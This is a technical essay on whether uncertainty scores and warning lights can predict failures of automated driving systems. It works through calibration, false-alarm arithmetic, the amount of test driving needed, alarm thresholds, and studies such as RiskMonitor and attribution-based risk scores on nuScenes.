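System A is perfectly calibrated but useless as a warning. System C ranks moments as well as B does, yet has a worse Brier score than A. Multiplying C's risk estimates by ten would turn it into B, but no correction to A's output could pick out the 200 dangerous moments. Zhu and Ebert make the same general point about weather forecasts, that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution.

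In Liu and colleagues' study of real crashes, a network received 0.3 seconds of dashcam video and estimated the chance of a collision in the next two seconds. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from the network's output to the observed outcomes, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.044 to 0.030, while AUROC stayed at 0.86.

Some training methods improve calibration but worsen discrimination. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found this effect with label smoothing, which trains a network toward slightly less than full certainty. A developer who reports only a lower calibration error may therefore have made the warning worse.

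A good score should also beat any forecast available without it. Siegert argues that the average rate is often too easy to beat when events follow known patterns. For a car, a fairer comparison might be a table of past failure rates by road type and weather, which needs no neural network.

### One failure in 100 hours

Suppose a driving automation system fails once in 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, and a monitor should raise an alarm during the three seconds before the failure. That leaves 359,997 safe seconds. The monitor flags 95% of the seconds before failures (its recall) and 1% of the safe seconds (its false alarm rate). In 100 hours, on average, it produces

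correctly flagged seconds = 0.95 × 3 = 2.85

falsely flagged seconds = 0.01 × 359,997 ≈ 3,600

precision = 2.85 / (2.85 + 3,600) ≈ 1/1,264

Precision is the share of flagged seconds that precede a failure. The driver sees about 36 seconds of false alarms every hour, and precision is roughly one in 1,260. Perfect recall, which means flagging every second that precedes a failure, would only raise precision to one in 1,200, because nearly all flagged seconds come from safe driving.

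For half of the flagged seconds to be right, the monitor could falsely flag only 2.85 seconds in 100 hours, or about one second every 35 hours. That is a false alarm rate of 2.85/359,997, or about 8 in a million.

The general formula, with *π* for the share of seconds that precede a failure, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate, is

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The original monitor has an excellent AUROC of 0.97 if its score has only two values, alarm and no alarm. A flagged second is about 95 times as likely as an average second to precede a failure, but the risk is still only 0.08%, well below the 0.5% threshold for a handover in the earlier example. Calibration measures also fail to expose a useless score when failures are this rare. A system that always reports zero risk has an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.000008, both close to perfect.

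A false alarm rate of 1% is realistic for a research system. *LSRE* (2025) used 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator to test a monitor that recognises unsafe traffic situations. The monitor's classifier raised false alarms on 8.29% of video frames. A filter that smooths out brief fluctuations reduced this to 0.98%, or about 35 seconds of false alarms per hour of driving.

A driver experiences several flagged seconds in a row as one alarm. If falsely flagged seconds come in runs of six, 36 of them an hour make six false alarms, or 600 for every failure. The unit of counting can change the reported rate considerably. At one alarm setting, Wang and Zhou found false alarms in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of the longer windows, and they stress that neither figure is a rate per driving hour. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of takeovers in real driving, avoids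 this problem by fixing the number of false alarms per hour and counting the takeovers that a model still catches.

Takeovers are much more common than failures. The BATON benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers in 162 hours of driving, or about 11 an hour, which is roughly 1,100 times the failure rate in the example. At that rate, a monitor that predicted takeovers with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would be right in nearly half of the seconds it flagged. High precision on takeovers is therefore weak evidence that a monitor could predict failures.

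*VZCrash* (2026) tested software that detects crashes from motion sensors on data from a real fleet. Over 48 hours, about 123,000 vehicles recorded 735,000 episodes of harsh driving, with roughly 5,100 harmless episodes for every crash. A simple physics-based rule wrongly flagged 780 episodes, or about one in 940, but only 12% of its detections were real crashes. A trained network made only 10 false detections, and 91.5% of its detections were real crashes. Very low false alarm rates are therefore possible, but detecting a crash is easier than predicting a failure because the crash has already happened and jolted the sensors.

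### How much driving a test needs

A developer who sees no false alarms in a test can't conclude that the rate is zero. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of producing an event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

With 95% confidence, then, the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If the test produces a single event, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

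A developer needs about 300 hours without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 100 hours. Showing that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 8 in a million seconds takes 375,000 independent seconds, or 104 hours, without a false alarm. Recall, the share of failures the monitor catches, takes longer to test because only failures count as trials. The monitor must catch about 60 failures in a row for the developer to show that it misses fewer than 5%, which takes about 6,000 hours of driving at one failure per 100 hours.

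The 104 hours are a minimum, because neighbouring seconds are not independent. A 20-minute drive on one road in low sun contains 1,200 seconds, but if the monitor raises no false alarm in the first, it will probably raise none in most of the others. In the extreme case, each 20-minute drive is either free of false alarms or full of them, and so counts as only one trial. The developer would then need 375,000 drives, or 125,000 hours. The real requirement is between 104 and 125,000 hours and depends on how varied the driving is.

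Xiong and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole scenes when they calculate the uncertainty in their results. Their simulator test of RiskMonitor produced 28,025 samples from only 14 scenes. For the simpler version of the monitor, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.63 to 0.88. A standard formula that treats the samples as independent would give an interval only about 0.01 wide. They also say that their 50 minutes of recorded test driving are too short to measure a rate of one false alarm per hour. Even with no false alarms, 50 minutes would only show that the rate was below 3.6 an hour.

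Setting the alarm threshold requires separate data. Grewal and colleagues estimated their thresholds from one sunny simulator run for each of three groups of tests. In work on robots, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports that five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate. Five are too few under the conformal recipe from the previous section because *k* is (5 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up to 6, and there are only five scores. For an error rate of 8 in a million, the recipe needs about 125,000 calibration examples.

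Researchers can get more failures by testing on dangerous scenes, but this changes the precision. Xiong and colleagues tested the fuller version of RiskMonitor on recorded driving with UniAD. At the threshold that caught half the collisions, 63% of its alarms were correct. In the simulator, where collisions made up half the samples instead of 8%, AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.87, but precision at the same recall was 95%. If the monitor had the same recall and false alarm rate in the 100-hour example as in the simulator, only about one flagged moment in 6,400 would be correct. This assumes that the monitor raises false alarms as often on ordinary roads as in staged emergencies.

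### New weather and new software

A calibration result applies only to the combination of score, driving model and driving conditions that was tested, because moments with the same reported risk can have quite different true risks.

Suppose a system reports a 1% risk of failure at 10,000 moments, and 100 of them end in failure. Of these moments, 9,000 were in good light and led to 10 failures, while 1,000 were in low sun and led to 90. The system is calibrated for this mixture. In winter, half of the moments at which it reports 1% might be in low sun. If the failure rate in each kind of light stayed the same, the true risk when the system reports 1% would be about 4.6%, although neither the car nor the monitor had changed.

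A software update can make the reported risk too high or too low. If the new version handles low sun as well as good light, only about 11 of the original 10,000 moments will end in failure, and a reported risk of 1% will be about nine times the true risk. If retraining makes the members of an ensemble agree more closely without making them more accurate, the reported risk will fall while the true risk stays the same. Testing the driving model alone would not reveal this mismatch, so developers have to test the new model and its monitor together.

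A large fleet makes this easier. If 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they cover 6,000 hours in six days, enough for about 60 failures in the earlier example. But somebody still has to identify the failures, and six days of driving in June would barely test the score in low winter sun, when it may be wrong.

Another option is to adjust the alarm threshold while the system is in use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* tests this with robots, updating the threshold only after successful episodes. The adaptive monitor raised false alarms in 8–9% of successful episodes in most tests, but in 19–37% when several changes combined and failures became frequent. In one set of tests, updating the threshold after every episode, including failures, reduced the share of failing episodes that the monitor flagged from 94% to 29%. A car that adapted in this way would therefore need a way to identify which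 of its recent drives had gone well.

### Hazards that are still hidden

Liu and colleagues note that identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. More data and better calibration can't remove this uncertainty, so the best possible score is P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the chance of failure given everything the car can observe now (*x*).

Li and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian hidden behind a kiosk, whom the car's own sensors can't detect. Suppose that on one pass in 10,000 a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, and that the camera images until then look the same on every pass. The system should then estimate a 0.01% risk of collision on every pass, including the one that ends in a collision. If its confidence fell only on that pass, it would be by chance, though the kiosk may be a good reason to slow down every time.

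This limits recall. If a share *h* of failures comes from moments that look just like safe driving, a monitor can flag those moments only as often as it flags safe ones:

maximum recall = (1 − *h*) + *hf*

When 30% of failures are hidden in this way, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate can't exceed 70.3% recall, and no monitor can exceed an AUROC of 0.85. Another sensor might help, but a larger network would not. Li and colleagues' system, for example, receives detections from roadside sensors. In 72 simulated scenarios where they removed pedestrians from the car's own sensor data, the planner alone collided in 50 and the full system in 19.

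It is unclear how many failures on real roads are caused by hazards hidden from the car. In the simulator data that Li and colleagues used for training, the car could see 97.7% of the 7,158 things that made the expert driver brake. Hidden hazards probably cause a larger share of collisions than of braking, because a driver who sees a hazard early can brake in time.

A monitor can sometimes recognize danger even when the driving model has missed the hazard. Depending on the planner, 11–21% of the collisions in Xiong and colleagues' recorded test data involved an object that the planner had not detected. The simpler version of RiskMonitor still usually ranked these moments as riskier than safe ones (AUROC 0.82–0.89). But when its threshold was set to flag 10% of safe moments, it caught a smaller share of these collisions than of collisions with detected objects.

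Many failures also build up over several seconds. A car in the middle of its lane might have 0.9 metres between its wheels and the line. If it starts to drift sideways at 0.3 metres per second, it will cross the line three seconds later, and its position and heading will show the drift before then. Errors in a model's output can also be detectable from the output alone. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, a monitor that received only LaneSegNet's finished lane maps predicted large errors in them with an AUROC of 0.825.

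These traces are weaker further ahead of the failure. In Grewal and colleagues' simulator, the average recall of a ten-network ensemble fell from 100% one second before failure to 88% three seconds before. Ten seconds before the drifting car crosses the line, it is still in the middle of its lane and heading straight. The low sun and worn markings are already visible, but they are just as visible on many stretches the car will drive without trouble.

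## Why a confident or not-confident indicator faces the same difficulty

Failure probabilities are hard to estimate and take thousands of hours to check, so a developer might instead show the driver a light with two states, confident and not confident. The car in the low sun would only have to change the light in time, without working out whether its risk was 0.2% or 0.4%. Cars on sale already have a two-state display for lane markings, though some compute finer values internally. Yang and colleagues found a confidence level from 0 to 3 in Hyundai's data and a continuous probability in Honda's. To compare the makes, they had to choose which values counted as *not detected*, and they chose 0 for Hyundai and anything below 0.5 for Honda.

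### A score with a threshold

In machine learning, a model with a *reject option* may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. Their definition combines a model *h*, a confidence score *g* and a threshold *τ*:

output = *h*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, and no answer otherwise

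A two-state light works the same way, but it has to change seconds before the failure because a car must be steered continuously, whereas a program reading letters can skip a blurred one. The light's score must therefore describe the next few seconds as well as the current image.

The indicator's threshold may be hidden. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes models that treat rejection as one more possible output. Nobody sets a threshold on such a model by hand, but training typically penalizes errors and, less heavily, rejections. The ratio between the two penalties determines how likely an error must be before the model rejects. Hecker and colleagues trained their failure predictor to choose between two classes, *safe* and *hazardous*. A network like this computes a probability for each class, and choosing the more probable one sets the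 threshold at 50%.

Any two-state indicator has one recall and one false alarm rate, and lowering its warning threshold raises both. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a forecast of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as protection against it. The threshold that minimises average losses gives a false alarm rate of 8% and, on Stephenson's formula, a recall of about 48%. To limit the worst monthly losses, a user of the same forecast should accept a false alarm rate of 23%, which brings recall to 75%.

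The car computes the light from the score, so the light adds no information, and the score can't be recovered from it. Keith and Mason, two Australian meteorologists, argue that airport forecasts lose considerable economic value when forecasters issue them as a plain yes or no. Part of the reason is that users differ. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* makes this point about medicine, where different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for treatment. A driver who is reading a phone needs a warning at a lower risk than one who is already watching the road, so a single fixed threshold can't suit both.

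### When the light should change

Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, *B* the benefit of a warning that comes before a failure, and *p* the probability of failure. A warning has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives *p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

This is equivalent to Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states in terms of the penalty for rejecting and the penalty for an error. The rule also gives the 1/200 threshold in the earlier handover example, where the net benefit *B* is 199 times *C*.

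Medical researchers use the same arithmetic. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* counts missing a cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so doctors should act when the risk is above 20%. The ratio of harms can also be worked out from the threshold. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats at a 5% risk implies that an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

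The threshold determines how much data a developer needs to test the score at that level of risk. To measure the failure rate there with a standard error of 20% of its value, the developer needs about 25 × *B*/*C* independent moments with risk at the threshold.

| *B* as a multiple of *C* | Warn above a risk of | Independent moments needed near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 20% | 100 |
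| 19 | 5% | 475 |
| 199 | 0.5% | 4,975 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 25,000 |

Preventing a crash could easily be worth 1,000 needless glances at the road, so the light would have to change when the risk of a crash reaches about 0.1%. If one second in a thousand carries that much risk, collecting 25,000 such seconds takes about 7,000 hours of driving, even if neighbouring seconds were independent. A threshold of 50% would be much easier to test, but it implies that a timely warning does no more good than a false alarm does harm.

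At a threshold of 0.1%, the light can be worth having even if up to 999 in 1,000 warnings are false. The monitor in the 100-hour example gives 600 false alarms per failure, so it would be useful if a timely warning were worth 1,000 false alarms, but not if it were worth 500.

This assumes that the driver keeps responding. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the cost rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, they lose $60 together, while a wolf that kills three sheep costs them $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever the risk is at least 10%, so up to nine in ten of his cries may be false. But in the fable, the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

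Roulston and Smith then assume that compliance falls as false alarms increase. In their simplest model, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold. The best threshold in that model is about 58%, even when responding costs almost nothing. For rare events and users who tolerate few false alarms, raising the threshold in this way reduces expected costs by less than 5%, because forecasts are rarely certain enough to make these users act. Roulston and Smith say the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. To choose a threshold, a developer therefore needs to know how drivers will react to the light as well as how harmful a crash would be.

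### What the two states imply

Each state of the light has its own failure rate. In research on selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, *selective risk* is the average loss among the answers a model gives. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) pairs it with *coverage*, the share of cases the model answers. For a car, selective risk corresponds to the failure rate while the light shows confident, and coverage to the share of driving time it shows confident. A developer needs to report both, because a light that shows confident only on empty, straight roads at noon may have a very low failure rate but be of little use.

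In the 100-hour example, about one in 2.4 million seconds marked confident precedes a failure, compared with one in 1,264 seconds marked not confident. The developer has to measure these probabilities on real driving, just as it would if the dashboard displayed them.

The failure rate while the indicator shows *confident* is also an average over moments with very different risks. Suppose the indicator switches to *not confident* when the risk of failure reaches 0.1%. If the risk is 0.0001% for 99% of the time that the indicator shows *confident*, and 0.09% for the other 1%, when the sun is low, the average is about 0.001%. In low sun, the driver faces about 90 times the average risk while the indicator still shows *confident*.

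A driver is likely to read *confident* as a promise that the car will cope. A displayed risk of 0.001% at least shows that failures happen, while the word doesn't indicate how often they do. Experience then strengthens the driver's trust, because failures without a warning are rare. If the car fails once in 100 hours and the indicator shows *confident* before one failure in 20, a driver will meet a failure without warning about once in 2,000 hours, or once every five and a half years at an hour a day. Yang and colleagues estimate that 8% of the seconds marked *detected* in the difficult driving they studied had degraded lane visibility. They warn that drivers may keep relying on the system and respond too late.

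### Flicker near the threshold

A score that hovers near the threshold makes the light switch back and forth. Suppose the car computes its score ten times a second and each reading is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, independently of the last. The light will switch five times a second on average. In practice, errors often last longer than a tenth of a second, so the light usually flickers more slowly.

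Production displays switch more often in some difficult conditions. Yang and colleagues found that when something covered the lane markings, the status changed from *detected* to *not detected* about four times as often as on clear markings. In the Honda, the median outage lasted three to four seconds. These short outages may reflect real gaps in what the camera could see, so they don't prove that the score is noisy.

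Engineers can steady the light by averaging recent readings. Averaging the last 25 readings reduces independent noise fivefold, but when the risk is rising steadily, the average lags behind it by about 1.2 seconds. That lag cuts a three-second warning, which is already barely longer than the average Level 3 takeover time, to 1.8 seconds.

A delay also raises the right threshold, because a later warning prevents less harm. If smoothing reduces *B* from 1,000 to 500 times *C*, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the light comes on even later.

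Engineers can also use two thresholds, so that the warning starts when the risk reaches 0.1% and ends only when it falls below 0.05%. This doesn't reduce the lead time, but every false alarm lasts longer. If engineers raise the upper threshold to make up for that, they delay the warning again.

### What a light makes easier

A light demands less accuracy than a percentage in one respect, because the score has to be right only near the threshold where the light changes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows this for Chow's rule. If the cost of rejecting is 0.2, the model should answer whenever its probability of being right exceeds 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Similarly, a car that mistakes a 5% risk for a 20% risk will still show the correct state if its light changes at 0.1%.

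The score doesn't have to be a probability. Rabanser and Papernot point out that recalibrating the scores without changing their order doesn't change which cases the model accepts, as long as the share of accepted cases stays the same. An engineer can therefore skip calibration and choose the threshold from measured recall and false alarm rates. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend this approach over Chow's rule when the probabilities are only estimates, as they always are in a car.

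But this method also needs many failures. With *π* again standing for the share of seconds that precede a failure, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as

rise in recall / rise in false alarm rate > (*C*/*B*) × (1 − *π*)/*π*

Stephenson derives an equivalent condition for weather warnings. If we apply it to each second of the 100-hour example, with *B* at 1,000 times *C*, the right-hand side is 120. Each increase of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate must then raise recall by at least 1.2 percentage points. In 6,000 hours of driving, only 180 seconds come just before a failure, and 1.2% of them is about two seconds, from one or two failures. That is far too little evidence for choosing between neighbouring thresholds.

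The score must also rank moments correctly around the threshold. In Rabanser and Papernot's image-recognition experiments, temperature scaling barely helped the models choose which images to reject, and ensembles of five networks helped most. On corrupted images or scans from a different hospital, the models' rankings were further from perfect, and the models were confidently wrong more often.

Engineers who set a single threshold also assume that the score is equally reliable everywhere, as Hendrickx and colleagues note. In the earlier example, the same score means a much higher risk in low sun than in good light. Engineers could set a separate threshold for each condition, but they would need enough recorded failures in each.

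### Blocked cameras and the end of the map

A two-state indicator can also rest on observable facts, such as a blocked camera or the end of a mapped road, and these suit it best. The rule needs no estimate of the chance of failure, and a driver can take in the result at a glance. The rule is also easy to test, since an engineer can cover a lens many times in an afternoon. The map shows where the mapped road ends, so the car can warn the driver minutes in advance.

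Hendrickx and colleagues describe a similar design, in which a separate filter decides which cases reach the model. They value it because anyone can see why the filter rejected a case, but the design can't always use the model's mistakes.

Some observable conditions still need a threshold, because dirt may cover 2% of a lens or 40%, and glare varies in strength. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, opened an investigation in October 2024 into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system handles poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency began an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is concerned that the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and dust, or gave no alert until the last moment. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA describes this as a potential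 failure to alert drivers in time for them to respond. The agency has not yet established a defect, but the case shows that detecting poor visibility in time may be difficult.

Rules also miss failures that happen in permitted conditions. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by Tesla's system, which appear to happen most often at intersections. A car can reach an intersection with a clean camera and an accurate map and still misjudge a signal.

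A developer could add a rule for each known weakness, such as showing *not confident* at every intersection or whenever the sun is low and ahead. Suppose the system fails once every 100 hours on average, and low sun accounts for 5% of driving time and half of all failures. In 100 hours, the low-sun rule would keep the warning on for five hours and cover half a failure on average, or ten hours of warning per failure covered. To find the few dangerous seconds within those hours, the car would again need a score that separates them from the rest.

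## Tests on recorded driving

A score has to rank moments correctly to find the few dangerous seconds in hours of driving in low sun, and recorded drives are the easiest way to test this. Researchers feed real camera images to a driving model, let it plan, and check whether the score was higher when the plan was bad. These tests are open-loop, so the car in the recording follows the path its human driver took, whatever the model plans.

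### Handing over a quarter of the drive

Hecker and colleagues describe their 2018 study as the first attempt to predict the failures of a driving model. They used recordings from a roof-mounted camera in Switzerland and tested the failure predictor on one third of the sequences, which neither it nor the driving model had trained on. They counted a moment as hazardous if the model would depart too far from the human's driving within two seconds. They tried three definitions of "too far" and trained a separate predictor for each.

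To test the predictors, they ranked the scenes by predicted risk and assumed that a human drove the riskiest ones. They compared this with two other ways of choosing the same amount of human driving. One handed over at regular intervals, and the other handed over when Monte Carlo dropout showed the most uncertainty. The trained predictor beat both. These are its gains over regular intervals when the human drives 25% of the time:

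| A failure is a departure of at least | Reported gain in safety | Implied share of failures avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 5° or 2 km/h | 19.0% | 37% |
| 7° or 3 km/h | 64.7% | 54% |
| 10° or 5 km/h | 153.7% | 70% |

The last column is based on reading the gain as a ratio of the failures that remain under each policy. Regular handovers would leave 75% of failures, and dividing that by 2.537 gives about 30%. The gain can't be a ratio of failures avoided, because the largest gain at 40% human driving, 349.9%, would then mean avoiding 180% of the failures.

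So the predictor does much better than chance on large departures, but the driver has to take the wheel for 15 minutes of every hour. Hecker and colleagues suggest that noise in the recorded steering and speed explains the weaker result for small departures. The result may also be weaker because, if half of all moments count as hazardous, flagging a quarter of all moments can catch at most half of the hazardous ones.

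The calculation favors the handover in two ways. It assumes that the human takes over instantly, and it counts none of the human's driving as a failure, because the human's steering and speed are the standard of correctness.

It is also unclear how much the predictor learned about danger. The driving model failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no route. A map of intersections might have predicted many of the same failures, and neither comparison tests that.

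### Errors in predicting other road users

A car can also fail because it wrongly predicts what another road user will do. Shao and colleagues tested whether uncertainty reveals such errors, using 13,248 recorded paths of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at one intersection with traffic lights. Five networks predicted each road user's next manoeuvre from three seconds of movement.

The ensemble's highest probability separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 for single networks. Shao and colleagues then tested the same ensemble on two intersections it had not been trained on. The AUROC was 0.91 at the one in Bulgaria but only 0.79 at the one in the United States.

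The ensemble's predictions were less accurate in Bulgaria than at the home intersection, but its confidence was about the same. The highest probability averaged 88.0% in Bulgaria and 87.7% at home. The ensemble could still rank its predictions, but a fixed confidence threshold would have produced few extra warnings in Bulgaria, even though the ensemble made more mistakes there.

Shao and colleagues also tried to detect large errors in predicted paths. They discarded the most uncertain predictions first and measured the average error of those that remained. A score of 0 means this worked no better than discarding at random, and 1 means it worked as well as discarding by the true error. Trajectron++, a widely used path predictor, scored between 0.68 and 0.92. PGP, which led the ranking on nearly every measure when its developers released it, scored between 0.23 and 0.39. PGP draws random samples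 and then groups similar paths together, and Shao and colleagues suspect that these steps distort the spread they used to compute uncertainty.

They call uncertainty promising but advise using it *with caution*, mainly because a score that works on one predictor may nearly fail on another, even a more accurate one. The best score for their own path predictor, which reached 0.73 to 0.81 on average path error, used the spread of paths for the manoeuvre the road user actually made. A car would learn that manoeuvre only afterwards, so this result deserves less weight. A version that did not need this information reached 0.64 to 0.69.

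A car can wrongly predict what another road user will do and still drive safely. If it expects a cyclist behind it to turn left and the cyclist goes straight, the car's plan may be just as safe.

### What the plan depends on

More recent studies look at the car's own plan. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, asked whether a plan is riskier when it depends on a small part of what the cameras see. (This team is not the one that studied lane displays in production cars.)

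They tested three end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives with six cameras per car. For each moment, they covered parts of the images and measured how far the planned path moved. A region gets a high weight if the path barely changes when only that region is visible, and changes a lot when that region is hidden. The weights, scaled so that all pixels of all cameras add up to one, give three statistics:

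- The entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the weight of one pixel. It is low when the plan depends on few pixels.
- The spatial variance, which is the average squared distance of the weight from its centre within each image. It is low when the weight sits in one spot.
- The Gini coefficient across cameras, Σ |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / (2 × 6 × Σ *m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ is the total weight in camera *i* and the upper sum runs over all pairs of cameras. It is 0 if all six cameras matter equally and 0.83 if only one matters.

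A simple regression combined the three statistics into a score that predicts whether the planned path would overlap a recorded object. The average AUROC was 0.77, and it stayed there when Yang, Liu and colleagues fitted the regression on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest. The score had a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, with trajectory error, the average distance between the planned path and the human's. If score and error both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen moments has the larger error about 60% of the time.

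Busy scenes might explain all this, since a crowded street could both change the weights and make planning harder. So Yang, Liu and colleagues tried to predict collisions from the scene alone. They first used the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their balance across cameras. They then used ten other measures, such as the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles.

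| Planner | AUROC, three attribution statistics | AUROC, three object measures | AUROC, ten other scene measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.768 | 0.611 | 0.702 |
| UniAD | 0.770 | 0.552 | 0.689 |
| GenAD | 0.765 | 0.635 | 0.477 |

The attribution statistics did best on every planner, though their lead over the ten scene measures was modest on BridgeAD and UniAD. On GenAD, the ten measures combined scored below chance, even though one of them, the car's speed, reached 0.648 alone. A good combination should not do that badly, so the controls may be weaker than they look.

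The car's speed had a rank correlation of 0.40 with UniAD's trajectory error, against 0.30 for the three statistics from the attribution maps. Speed did better partly because a faster car covers more ground and so misses by more metres. All the scene measures and statistics together reached 0.48, so the maps still added some predictive information.

The method is too slow to run in a car today, taking about three minutes per moment on GenAD and 21 minutes on UniAD. RISE, an older way of computing the weights, was even slower and gave a lower AUROC, between 0.64 and 0.73. For now, the statistics can help engineers find weaknesses in a planner before releasing it.

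### What an AUROC of 0.77 means for a warning light

Suppose somebody made the method fast enough. An AUROC of 0.77 describes only how well the score ranks moments, but a light needs a threshold, and a driver experiences recall and false alarms. To translate, we can assume that the scores of safe and pre-failure moments follow two bell curves of equal width. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and *f* for the false alarm rate,

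recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(*f*))

| AUROC | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate | Recall at a 10% false alarm rate | False alarm rate needed for 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| 0.77 | 10% | 41% | 59% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.97 | 63% | 92% | 8% |

The assumption is rough but seems good enough to use. For RiskMonitor on UniAD, the formula gives a recall of about 46%, while Xiong and colleagues measured 50% at the same false alarm rate.

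At 0.77, a warning light that catches nine in ten failures would be on for more than half of safe driving. If engineers made it less sensitive, so that it gave 36 seconds of false alarms an hour, it would catch one pre-failure second in ten. At that setting, in the earlier example of one failure in 100 hours, about one in 12,000 flagged seconds would precede a failure.

In a related test, Yang, Liu and colleagues counted the tenth of moments with the largest trajectory errors as bad. When they flagged the 10% of moments with the highest scores, 40–42% of the flags were right, four times the rate of random flagging. When they flagged 20%, they caught 61–64% of the bad moments, but only about 31% of the flags were right. These figures depend on one moment in ten being bad. Yang, Liu and colleagues warn against reading an AUROC of about 0.77 as evidence that a planner is safe to deploy.

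A monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 is still far from usable as a warning light. Xiong and colleagues grouped neighbouring moments into episodes and counted how many collision episodes RiskMonitor caught at different false-alarm rates. Depending on the planner, it caught 34–54% of them with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71–84% with one every 30 seconds. An alarm counted as a catch even if it came after the episode had begun.

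A simple geometric rule came close to RiskMonitor's performance. It raised an alarm when the planned path came within a metre of the path the planner predicted for another road user. When Xiong and colleagues set it to catch 30% of the collisions, 57–77% of its alarms were correct, depending on the planner. But the rule gave a score of zero to every moment without a predicted conflict, and those moments included 39–55% of the collisions. RiskMonitor's advantage is mostly in detecting these collisions, which the planner's own predictions don't reveal.

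The choice of monitor and label can change the result as much as the choice of method. On the planner VAD, Xiong and colleagues' RiskMonitor predicted approaches to within one metre of another road user with an AUROC of 0.91. Advani and colleagues used the same planner, the same recordings and a similar one-metre limit, but every monitor they tried scored about 0.70. Their monitors were deliberately simple, whereas RiskMonitor received the predicted distance to each road user as an input. They also measured distance using each vehicle's true orientation, while Xiong and colleagues used boxes aligned with the axes. Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes.

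These three studies are not fully independent, because they all test on the same 150 nuScenes scenes. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, which makes 50 minutes of driving in total. If this kind of monitor happens to work unusually well on those streets, all three results make it look better than it is.

### Plans that nobody drives

All of these tests of driving models compute failure from a path that no car followed. The planners in Xiong and colleagues' test entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. That rate is far higher than a real car's would be, partly because the label counts any approach within a metre, and partly because the test takes each three-second plan as final, while a real car would replace it several times before the three seconds were up. The recording can't show whether the planner would have corrected itself.

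Differences between a plan and what the human driver did are even harder to interpret. Suppose a light turns green and the human accelerates at 2 m/s². A planner that does the same one second later is on average 2.5 metres behind over the three seconds after the human starts, measured every half-second. That exceeds the two-metre limit that Advani and colleagues used, so a slightly slow start counts as a failure. Such timing differences are common. Three seconds ahead, 79% of VAD's plans were more than a metre off along the road, but only 32% were that far off to the side.

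The reverse error, missing a real failure, is more dangerous. For example, a planner that always drifted left at 0.2 metres per second would end each plan 0.6 metres from the human's path. The average distance would be 0.35 metres, so no plan would count as a failure. The drift doesn't add up in the test because each new image comes from where the human drove. On the road it would, and a car with 0.9 metres to spare would cross the line after four and a half seconds. The recording helped Hecker and colleagues' model even more, because the model's inputs included the human's own steering and speed up to a quarter of a second earlier.

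*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports on a planner, VaVAM, driving in a simulator built from nuScenes scenes. The planner's plans lay a median of 1.2 metres from the human driver's path in episodes that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 metres in episodes it completed. For this planner, a monitor trained to flag departures from the human's path could have flagged the completed episodes rather than the collisions.

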